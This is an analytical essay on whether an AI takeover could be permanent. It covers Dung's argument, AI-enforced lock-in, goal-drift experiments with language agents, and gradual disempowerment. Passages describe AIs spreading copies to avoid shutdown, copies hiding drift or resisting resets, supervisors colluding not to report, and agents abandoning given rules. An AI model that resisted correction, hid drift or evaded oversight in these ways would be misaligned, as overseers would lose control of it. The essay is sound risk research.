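The threshold does support the narrower claim that a united AI regime with no serious opponents would not need superintelligence to survive. It does not show whether such a regime could keep humans from becoming serious opponents.

### How "permanently" became part of the premise

Later versions of the argument rely less on a singleton. Carlsmith does not assume that AI progress will be fast or that one system will end up in charge. In his view, many AIs with similar abilities could compete and still leave humans without power. He compares humans in that situation to chimpanzees, who have no say in human affairs even though no single human rules the world.

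The argument applies more widely without a singleton, but the singleton was the reason nobody could undo the takeover. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes Carlsmith's premise that power-seeking by AI systems will scale "to the point of permanently disempowering all of humanity". That covers both losing control and never regaining it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the premise as "full disempowerment", which leaves open how long it would last.

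The philosopher Leonard Dung combines the two claims even more clearly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes his argument in its review of loss-of-control scenarios. It goes, in slightly shortened form:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity can build such AI by then, someone will.
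3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it tries to do something other than what its designers want.
4. If there is misaligned AI of this kind, some of it will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed when it tried. The first premise therefore has to establish both that an AI could take control and that it could keep control forever.

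Dung denies that this requires superintelligence. He thinks an AI might only need to surpass humans in some areas that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. AIs also think fast, never tire and can coordinate almost instantly. Anyone with enough computing power to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. People might give them control of important infrastructure. If an AI had spread copies of itself across the internet, nobody could simply switch it off.

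Most of this explains how an AI could take control. The last two points also help explain how it could keep control, since distributed copies and control of infrastructure would make it hard to remove, but Dung does not argue separately that it would stay in power permanently. Early in the paper, he says he will often omit the word "permanent" for brevity. The distinction matters less for his argument because he considers extinction, which is necessarily permanent, the most likely form of disempowerment. He reasons that an AI that didn't need human labour would have little reason to keep people alive.

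But if people survive a takeover, the AI might not keep control forever. Someone might think it 60% likely that humanity will be able to build an AI that could take control by 2100, and 50% likely that such an AI could also keep control forever. On these made-up numbers, Dung's first premise has a probability of 30%. A reader who considered only the takeover would put it at 60% and so overestimate the probability of the conclusion.

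Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanent loss needs evidence beyond what would show severe harm or long disruption, and that even a failure to recover by some date would not prove recovery impossible. They agree that an AI could have a dangerous amount of influence without outperforming people at everything. But they don't think this shows that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent loss, because it doesn't explain why people could not restore their influence.

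### Whether an AI that can take power can also keep it

Dung could reply that permanence hardly needs a separate defence. An AI that can take control from people who still own the factories, command the armies and run the courts should usually be able to keep it once those people have lost all of these.

This is a good reply if the AI won through superior intelligence, because after the takeover it would still have that advantage, along with whatever it had captured. In that case, superintelligence helps make the takeover permanent, even though the sustainability threshold suggested that it might not.

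The reply is much weaker if the AI never had to defeat anyone. The AIs in the scenario of the firms and ministries got their positions because they were cheap and competent. That people chose them is no evidence that they could resist removal if people changed their minds. They might still be very hard to remove, for instance because nobody else could keep food deliveries running, but that would have to be shown separately.

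An AI might also take power through an advantage that doesn't last. It could act during a war between humans, or exploit a security flaw that engineers later fix. It could have a weapon that others learn to copy, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb about four years after the United States built one. Or several AIs could take over together and then come into conflict, and the weaker side might offer humans a share of power in exchange for help.

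An AI that still needs people to mine metals and repair power lines would also find it hard to keep power, because it can't kill them all or take away all their tools. After taking over once, it would have to keep control every year over people who could organise and sabotage its equipment. Even with a 99% chance of keeping control each year, it would probably lose it within seventy years.

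## How human-level AI could keep an institution's goals fixed

An AI regime that nobody could overthrow might still end if its goals changed. For example, after centuries in power, its systems could come to believe that people should govern themselves, and hand control back. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could prevent such a change for a very long time. They assume AI systems that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence, because human-level AI is easier to reason about and their argument doesn't seem to need anything smarter. They also find it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would be enough.

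"AGI and Lock-In" makes three claims. AI would allow people to preserve detailed goals far into the future without losing any information. With enough investment, people could build AI institutions that competently pursue those goals until something outside stops them. And if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The paper argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and the technology might arrive some time after the first human-level AI.

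### Storing a goal in a mind

Written rules eventually meet cases that their writers never considered. The Bible still influences the world, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about dilemmas that new technologies have created. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a goal as a mind instead of as text. An AI could spend a long time with an institution's founders, discussing how their rules apply to odd cases, and keep enough data about them to predict what they would have said about other cases. If engineers learned to emulate human brains, the founders could store emulations of themselves.

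In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use this idea to enforce a constitution. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AI the means to do so, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AI when the text was unclear. It would keep copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant.

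Such a constitution could take control away from humans even if the AI did exactly what the drafters asked. Suppose that in 2100 they forbid all amendments. By 2200, most of the people who agreed to this are dead, and the living have no way to change the rules. They have no more influence than the subjects of the council that never resigns. The same technology could also protect a constitution that people can amend by voting.

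### Copies and errors

Computers occasionally corrupt the data they store, and over a million years even rare errors would add up. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them, and use the version most of them share. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three fails only when at least two are wrong, a chance of about 0.03% (3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus 0.01³). With eleven copies, at least six must be wrong, a chance of about 4.4 in 10 billion.

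Here is how long the data would typically survive if an institution compared and repaired its copies once a year:

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year | Half of such archives have failed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 70,000 years |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | about 1.6 billion years |

Error-correcting codes work better than plain copying because they can make long messages as reliable as needed while increasing their size by only a small factor. Calculations need protection too, since an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. A computer can run each step several times on different hardware and pass on the most common answer. The hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

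All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this assumption reasonable for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor, which would destroy every copy in the same building. Storing copies on different continents solves that problem, but it doesn't help if a cyberattack or a flaw in the repair software alters every copy in the same way. If the chance of such an event is 0.1% a year, even an archive with a thousand copies has at least a 0.1% chance of failing each year.

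### Goals that change through learning

Error correction makes sure that a program runs as written, but an AI's goals could shift even while its program runs perfectly. An AI that governs has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb, and this learning could change its goals unless they are stored separately, where the institution could protect them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experiences can change them, and the same may be true of AI. The concepts used to state the goals can also shift. For example, an AI told to protect "citizens" would have to decide at some point whether an emulated brain is one.

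An example in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) shows how ordinary learning can do harm. An AI agent uses a software tool to solve a hard geometry problem correctly. It then succeeds at a series of easy tasks without tools, learns to avoid using tools, and later gives a confident wrong answer. No hardware failed, and eleven perfect copies of the agent would all have the same bad habit.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could keep its goals fixed even if its individual AIs sometimes drifted. For routine work, it could repeatedly reset them to a thoroughly tested version. This wouldn't work for jobs that require years of accumulated knowledge, so AIs with less exposure to those jobs would supervise and retest the experienced ones. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block catastrophic ones. If drift were random, the institution could also put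 important questions to many AIs with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote.

If the institution faced a new kind of dilemma, it could start up the original AI as a judge. The judge would not have drifted beforehand, though it would still have to learn enough about the present to understand the case. To limit the influence of any one briefing, the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them debate both the case and how to brief the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several warning signs of drift. An informed judge might contradict something the original goal plainly stated. A less informed copy might hear a fair summary of the informed judge's reasoning and conclude that the judge had broken a rule. The verdict might also depend on the order of the arguments.

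These tests won't always separate drift from sensible adaptation. The three authors admit that a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible, so the less informed copy would need very strong grounds to object. People who test AI for armed forces already face a version of this problem. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that they have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable changes of plan, such as new priorities after fresh intelligence.

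The judge's dependence on briefings is also a weakness. A judge stored in 2100 and woken in 5000 could learn about the intervening 2,900 years only from records that other systems kept. If those systems had drifted, every copy of the judge could receive the same slanted account, even if the institution varied the order of the briefing.

When judges cannot agree, the institution could choose a mediocre but safe option, and build simple AIs to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from other AIs in future. A more cautious institution could ban philosophy, which would protect even an incoherent set of values because nobody would discover the contradictions. The most extreme step would be to halt technological progress and social change so that no new dilemmas arose. This might eventually destroy the institution, since it would never learn to leave the Earth, but the planet should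 remain habitable for another one or two billion years.

An institution might have to ban inquiry to keep some goals fixed. If careful moral reflection leads all minds to similar conclusions, an institution with very different goals could keep them only by refusing to reflect.

### What the argument assumes

The institution needs AIs that actually have the goal it wants to preserve. Giving an AI a chosen goal is called the *alignment problem*, and nobody has fully solved it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AIs don't have to be much smarter than people. Their values don't have to match the founders' exactly, since an AI that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge borderline cases as long as it stops all the clear violations. They also don't have to compete with unaligned AIs, because a dominant institution could forbid those. It could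 then use slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's inner workings for years before deploying it.

That last advantage exists only if the institution is already dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably aligned AIs, and tries to stay in charge. In their deliberately extreme example, the institution assigns one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the world's output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If prices kept falling at even the slowest of those rates, the annual cost would be about $19 trillion after twenty years.

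They doubt that an institution would have to go so far. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. Among such threats, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because centralised power might let a single hack do damage worldwide. An institution could also struggle to supervise unaligned AIs more capable than its own, so it might have to stay at the forefront of AI or ban more capable systems.

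The AIs in the scenario of the firms and ministries start out working for many organisations with different aims, and no single institution can forbid rival AIs or stop research that might change its values. The argument would apply to them only if they first merged or one group came to dominate the others.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their claims about storing information and about a dominant institution defending itself to be solid. They are less sure that people could align AIs and keep them aligned, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it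 more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents stick to their goals, though over hours of work rather than centuries. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. They gave each model a goal, such as maximising profit, then showed it emails and news articles promoting a competing one, such as cutting carbon emissions, but never ordered it to switch. They measured how much less of its budget the model invested in line with its goal than it did without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a drift score of 0.2. They averaged each score over 20 runs.

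The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when they stated the emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the stated goal was the model's only one. In a harder test, the model had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it was slightly slow to sell old ones in the hardest conditions.

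Those 240 runs are too few to establish the tiny error rates that a permanent regime would need. An agent that failed in 1% of runs would still have about a 9% chance of getting through 240 without a failure.

Arike and colleagues suspect that the models drifted mainly because they imitated their own earlier behaviour. The models that had drifted most in the original test also tended to do worst when the researchers replaced the models' past actions with random text. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

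Newer models resist pressure better but can pick up drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test with ten runs per experiment. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The other models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the share-trading tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler, most models coped well with the same kind of handover.

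An institution that relies on resets may not be able to stop its AI's goals from drifting. A restored AI remembers nothing, so it has to read its predecessor's files to find out what is going on, and it may pick up the predecessor's drift from them. *Agent Drift* (2026) likewise describes drift that builds up through shared memory while the models' weights stay the same. The institution could erase the files too, but the new copy would then know much less about its job.

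Majority votes work only if the copies don't all drift the same way. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow through 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per setting. One rule put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Late in the first test, a vote among the ten runs would have gone almost unanimously against the instructions.

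Different companies' models can share a bias too. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with assigned values in repeated conversations. Few characters drifted as the conversations went on. But where their final values differed from the assigned ones, the difference was in the same direction for all the models and varied mainly in size. An institution might therefore gain less than it hoped by using voters from several model families.

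In the coding tests, GPT-5 mini abandoned a written rule in favour of security, which it had probably learned to value in training, so its deeper values may not have changed at all. That would be a problem for people who wanted to control AI through a written constitution, but it would be little evidence that an AI regime would drift from goals it had learned in training. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that came from instructions, and they note that goals from training might behave differently. Trained values don't always favour caution, though. Another agent in the tests, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy when comments argued that personal data would be more useful.

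*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) is the clearest test of a reset. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 improve its own solutions to six programming problems in runs of 15 sessions, each up to 30 minutes long. The agent kept its code and notes between sessions but no memory of conversations, and the researchers restored a short statement of values to its original wording every time. Some agents received values that favoured bold changes, and others received values that favoured caution. The difference lasted to the end of the runs, when the bold agents outscored the cautious ones in roughly four out of five comparisons across the six problems. When agents were allowed to revise their own values, the gap narrowed because the best performers got worse and the worst got better. Restoring the text therefore seems to keep values in force,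 at least for the seven and a half hours that a run could last.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own instructions across 54 runs. The models started from a blank page, had no fixed text to return to, and decided what to add and when to stop. All six kept coming back to honesty, clarity and curiosity. These values persisted even in one run that Stroganov extended past 100 rewrites, although their wording kept changing. The study measured the content of the instructions, not the models' behavior. The same model also did all the rewriting within each run, so the stability could have come from its weights rather than from the written instructions.

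Training may be making AI models' values more uniform. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the values of later and larger Qwen models form tighter clusters. More uniform values could make a regime's AIs more predictable, but would also make them more likely to all share the same mistake.

### AIs that took power for themselves

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly leave out the case in which misaligned AIs have already taken over. They say only that if people fail to solve alignment, misaligned AIs are more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave it under human control. Their argument therefore covers institutions whose goals people chose. Anyone who uses it to argue that an AI takeover could be permanent has to show that it also works for AIs with goals nobody chose.

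These AIs would have an easier task than their former owners in one respect, because an AI trying to preserve its current goals only needs to copy itself, while people who want an AI-enforced constitution must put a particular goal into a machine. The copy starts with the same weights and so the same tendencies, whether or not anyone understands how they work. Resets and stored originals would preserve a misaligned AI just as well as an aligned one.

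Building a better successor would be much harder. If people failed to align human-level AI, AIs of about the same ability might fail to align the next model. The AIs would have some advantages, such as many workers and, if they faced no rivals, plenty of time. They could test a candidate in many simulated situations and have copies of themselves supervise it. They could also refuse to build successors and keep running the same model for thousands of years, but this would be safe only while nobody else built something better.

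Copies of an AI might not cooperate, because identical weights don't guarantee a shared goal. If each copy's goal is to preserve itself, as it would be for copies of a selfish person, then each copy has a different goal.

Self-regarding goals would also undermine resets. A copy that cares about its own survival may regard a reset as something close to death, which would give it a reason to hide signs of drift or resist the procedure. Its supervisors, who also face resets, would share that motive and might choose not to report it.

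Selfish AIs could still make deals. MacAskill describes treaties that AI would enforce indefinitely. Two countries could agree to align all their military and police AIs with a treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to verify this. Groups of AIs with different goals could do the same without merging into a singleton, and their treaty might exclude humans from power. But each side would have to be able to build an AI that faithfully served the treaty, and to read the other side's weights well enough to know that it had done so. This would require solving much of the alignment problem. Until then, they would depend on ordinary promises, which either side could break if it found a better ally, including a human one.

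## Whether the AIs in power need stable goals

An AI regime that can't keep its goals fixed will probably not last, because its systems will drift, split into factions or lose to rivals. But humans' loss of control is still permanent if no AI that holds power ever returns it to people or loses it to them.

### AI rulers who keep replacing one another

Suppose that AI factions run the world and a new one takes over every 20 years. One faction covers the deserts with solar panels, the next spends everything on mathematics, and a third breaks up into feuding companies. If no change of power can restore human control, humans never regain it, even though almost everything else about the world keeps changing. If each change has a 5% chance of restoring human control, there is about a 50% chance that humans regain it within 270 years.

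| Chance that a change of power restores human control | Half of such worlds have recovered after | Share still under AI rule after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 270 years | 8% |
| 1% | about 1,400 years | 61% |
| 0.1% | about 14,000 years | 95% |
| 0% | never | 100% |

Instability helps people as long as each change of power has some chance of returning control to them, but it makes no difference if that chance is zero. If power changed hands every five years instead of every 20, with the same 5% chance each time, half of these worlds would recover within about 70 years.

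Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees shows how the chance could be zero without anyone planning it. Human governments with all sorts of ideologies have replaced one another for thousands of years, and none has given chimpanzees a say. Chimpanzees can't take power themselves, and nobody competing for it needs their help. But people, unlike chimpanzees, can run a ministry or fix a power line about as well as a human-level AI can. People under AI rule might therefore be much more useful to a faction than chimpanzees are to a political party.

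If the values of AIs drifted at random, some faction would eventually decide that people should govern themselves. The chance of people regaining control would stay near zero only if something stopped such factions from arising, from winning power, or from returning it to people in a way that lasts. Competition might do this if factions that share decisions with people are always weaker than factions that don't. Pro-human factions would then keep losing, whatever the others wanted.

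### The gradual disempowerment argument

The best-known argument that competition could push people out of power comes from Kulveit and his co-authors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, argue that no AI has to seek power for this to happen. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
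2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. When AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI will chase those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one leads to losses in the others.
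6. If the losses continue together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that lives on income tax and needs soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If its revenue came from automated firms and its police were machines, it could neglect them and lose little. Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief system that killed its followers or stopped them from working used to disappear with them, but it could survive if AIs did the work and spread the ideas.

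If the fifth claim is true, the losses would be harder to repair. Automated firms could use their wealth to lobby for laws that let them operate without human directors. The state might agree because it depends on their taxes, and AI-produced media could make the arrangement seem normal. Voters who objected would have less money to campaign with and fewer officials who needed their support.

None of this requires superintelligence or stable goals. AI only has to be cheaper or better than people in most roles, which human-level AI would be by definition in many cases. The AIs running a ministry in 2150 could have quite different aims from those that ran it in 2100, and humans still wouldn't regain control as long as ministries that relied on people did worse.

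People would probably first face competition from other people who use AI, while humans still held every job title. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a stage in which teams of humans and AIs compete with humans working alone. The teams might win because they are more efficient, even if the AI distorts the human members' view of reality and the teams' work reflects human values less well.

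### Why the loss might be irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues say that this process could lead to an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". They give reasons to expect losses to reinforce one another, but they don't show that the losses could never be reversed. Many self-reinforcing processes stop. A bank run, for example, ends when the central bank steps in or when there is no money left to withdraw.

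Other versions of the argument have the same gap. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions come to treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more to AI. People's abilities then wither, they can no longer contest decisions, and their disempowerment becomes irreversible. Each step is plausible, but the last follows only if people who can't contest decisions now will never be able to. Sienicki and Sienicki treat present and permanent inability as separate conditions.

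In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Douglas and Cotton-Barratt (2025) help explain why people don't simply stop something once it gets bad enough. (Douglas is also an author of the gradual disempowerment paper.) Some threats damage people's ability to respond to them. A crime syndicate that intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, for example, becomes harder to prosecute with every success. People may lose the ability to understand the problem, act on it, or coordinate with others. Beyond some critical threshold, which usually comes well before they have lost everything, they can't recover without outside help.

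A toy model shows how that could happen. Suppose people lose 5 percentage points of their influence over society to AI each year, but win back an amount equal to a tenth of the influence they still have. At 60%, they lose 5 points and win back 6, so they recover. At 40%, they win back only 4, so their influence declines, slowly at first, and reaches zero after about 17 years. In this model, people can't recover once their influence falls below 50%.

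However, the model leaves out shocks. A war between AI factions might wreck so many machines that people's share of influence tripled. If their share had fallen to 20%, it would jump to 60% and they would recover, but if it had fallen to 10%, it would reach only 30% and start sliding again. A threshold therefore explains why people could fail to stop the slide, but not, by itself, why they would never get another chance. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt say they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this.

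The loss would be permanent only if human participation remained a disadvantage after every war, crash and change of rulers, no faction strong enough to bear that disadvantage chose to do so, and people couldn't take control by force. The gradual disempowerment argument supports the first condition in ordinary times. The support is much weaker after a disaster, when factories stand idle and human labour may be valuable again.

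Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to an earlier part of the argument. He says gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out strikes, political movements, resentment and open conflict, so they describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect, so fear of losing control could cause upheaval long before any AI could run a country. This is a good reason to doubt the slide would be smooth. But conflict doesn't always help the side that starts it, and a state that feared unrest might automate its police sooner.

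### Whether people would see it coming

People with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them whether everyone would soon lose power and, if so, choose a different arrangement. Tom Davidson develops this objection in the most detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human wages would disappear, but points out that humans initially own the capital. All income would go to these owners if AIs earned no wages, and humans could tax anything AIs did earn. Because people would have most of the money, they would also decide which films, news and companions sell, even if AIs made all of them.

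Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would lose power. They have strong selfish reasons to keep it, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, if people solve the technical problem of alignment, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

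Rule by a few humans would not count as disempowerment here, but it could be a step towards AI rule, since few people could object if the rulers handed their decisions to AIs. That route differs from the one Kulveit and his co-authors describe, and whether it led to a permanent loss of control would depend on the rulers and their heirs.

Jan Kulveit replied that people can own something on paper and have little say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had much control over the money. Today it still collects in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend the revenue. Kulveit expects AIs in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Another commenter on Davidson's post objected that British kings didn't lose power so peacefully,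 since one was beheaded, another was overthrown, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew this. On this reading, the closest parallel would be a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

Property would also be less secure if people couldn't earn wages. A worker who loses her savings can start again, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. People who lived entirely on dividends would depend on the state to enforce their property rights when it no longer needed their work. Davidson answers that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but the state today also depends on its citizens, and AI would remove that dependence.

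The main reply to the point about foresight is that people who act on it may lose to competitors who don't. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors imagines two competing teams of humans and AIs. One team tells its AIs to make it as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that its humans must be sure to stay in charge. He predicts that the first team will win and that its humans will lose power. Critics reply that the condition should put the second team at almost no disadvantage, because its AIs could compete just as hard and let their humans decide later what to do with the winnings.

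That works only if the second team knows that its AIs will hand over what they gain. The same author expects strong assurance of this to be very expensive, even if the AIs are perfectly aligned. A team that can't tell whether its AIs are trustworthy has to spend time and money on checks, which a more reckless team can skip.

Much depends on whether this spending is one-off or permanent. Suppose two companies start at the same size and would grow at the same rate, but one spends 2% of its resources on checks each year. After 34 years it is half the size of its rival, and after 200 years it is less than 2% of its rival's size. If the share spent on checks instead halves every decade, the careful company levels off at about two thirds of its rival's size, and its human owners keep much of their influence.

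If AI stopped improving at roughly human level, checking AIs would probably get easier, since people could study the same systems for decades. If AI kept improving gradually, each new generation would need new checks. Davidson's hope for a quick solution depends on millions of superintelligent AIs working on alignment. Without superintelligence, that help would be weaker, and AIs that were only somewhat misaligned might remain in use for a long time.

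Leaders could also fail to cooperate even if they saw the danger. One of the paper's authors suggests that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Others would then have to make similar deals or fall behind. He adds that there is no obviously correct way to share the gains from cooperation. In the strongest version of the argument Davidson could construct, two countries want to verify each other's AIs before signing a treaty. This would require inspecting the training data and code, which neither will show to an inspector it has no reason to trust. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely.

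Davidson also argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because by then they will understand the problems better and have better AI to help. Whether waiting is safe depends on how visible the damage is before people pass a critical threshold. In the toy model, people who began to resist in earnest only after losing 60% of their influence would be too late. If their income had kept rising, they might not have noticed anything wrong.

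### Selection among AIs

Competition among AIs might favour those that serve people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals want dominance because their ancestors had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. On this view, AI is more likely to flatter its users than to enslave them.

This is a fair objection to the idea that AIs will want power the way ambitious people do. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't rely on such a desire. The objection also depends on who selects the AIs. If AI-run companies buy most of their services from other AI-run companies, the AIs that spread will be the ones useful to companies. Selection for usefulness protects people only while they remain important customers, so the objection holds only if Davidson is right that people would keep their wealth.

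An AI might also care about people for their own sake. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this might not protect them for long, partly because AIs that keep more of their resources grow faster, so those that give much away become a smaller part of the population. A faction that gives people 2% of its resources each year would fall to half the size of an otherwise equal rival in about 34 years, but at 0.1% a year this would take nearly 700 years.

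The other reason is that help for people is a public good among the AIs that care about them. If one faction feeds a city, every faction that wants the city fed benefits. Suppose there are ten factions, and each values a dollar given to people as much as 30 cents of its own. Together they would gain three dollars' worth from each dollar given, but a faction that gave the dollar alone would lose 70 cents on balance. They could all agree to contribute, as taxpayers do, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

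Selection therefore gives some reason to think the chance of recovery is low, but not that it is zero. If sharing power with people barely weakens a faction, pro-human factions could survive for centuries, and one of them might hold power for long enough to restore human government. That government would then face the same competition from neighbours run by AI, unless the faction that restored it had first disarmed them or made them accept common rules. Feeding people may also take a shrinking share of a growing economy, while waiting for them to make decisions could become a greater disadvantage as everything else speeds up. Selection could therefore favour AIs that keep people comfortable and ignore their opinions.

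People are under selection too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who can live without AI and people who can't. Independent people have fewer children in normal times, but only they have children when the AI systems fail. If independence reduces the number of children by 10% and failures strike in 2% of generations, the family line that grows fastest in the long run has one independent member in five (2% divided by 10%). If AI becomes more reliable and failures strike in only 0.5% of generations, that share falls to one in twenty. The paper points out that the level of independence that selection favours may be too low for people to control AI. This could happen without anyone deciding to give up control, but human evolution is so slow that laws and schooling would probably matter more.

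### Whether rival AIs would want human allies

Rival AI factions might offer people a share of power in return for help. Two equally strong factions would each want any extra support they could get, and people could support whichever offered more. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, competition among AIs raises the share that people receive, up to a limit. But once the AIs no longer depend on people, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, however many AIs there are.

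Human-level AIs could depend on people for longer than a superintelligence would. A faction without enough robots would still need people to mine, build and repair, and even one with plenty might lose them in a war. Since people can do most jobs about as well as these AIs, their help would be worth roughly what it cost to build and run a machine to do the same work. That cost might be very low in peacetime but much higher after an attack on the chip factories.

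People might not gain control even if they were valuable allies to an AI faction. They may want the ability to correct AIs as well as a share of the wealth. Giving them food and money would use some of the faction's resources, whereas letting them correct it could change its goals. The faction would therefore prefer to offer comforts instead, and people who were hungry or frightened might accept. Factions that are copies of the same model, or that one developer runs, might also bargain as a single party and refuse to compete for people's support.

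The chance of recovery at each change of power could be 5% if, for example, there is a 50% chance that the contest is close, a 40% chance that human help would make a difference, a 50% chance that people obtain real power in return, and a 50% chance that the winner keeps its promise. The product is zero if AIs never need human help, but if they sometimes need it and keep their promises even rarely, each change of power carries a small chance of recovery, and the cumulative chance becomes substantial over enough changes.

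The winner's promise may be the weakest part of this, because once its rival is gone, the victorious faction no longer needs allies and could take back whatever it gave them. People would be safer if they received their share before the fighting ended, in a form that was hard to take back, such as control of the power stations that supply the faction's computers. A faction that was losing badly might agree to this, but one that expected to win probably wouldn't.

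## Whether humans could take back control by force

People who got nothing from bargaining with AI factions could still fight them. Wars depend on numbers, weapons and supplies as well as planning. People could expect to understand the plans of AIs of human ability and sometimes make better ones, which makes a war against them sound more winnable than one against a superintelligence. But the AIs considered here already hold most of the world's robots, weapons and factories, as they might a few decades into the scenario of the firms and ministries.

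The world of December 2026 is a long way from that. In a war today, AIs would depend on people for almost all physical work. Factories have several million industrial robots, but most are arms bolted to the floor, and people install and repair them. Some drones can pick out a target without a pilot, but people build them, charge them and carry them to the front.

### How many AIs there could be

The usual argument that human-level AIs could defeat humanity relies on how many of them there could be. Dung mentions hundreds of thousands of copies, but there could be far more. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If that many AIs worked together against people, and used their earnings to rent more computers, none of them would have to be cleverer than a capable human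 for them to win.

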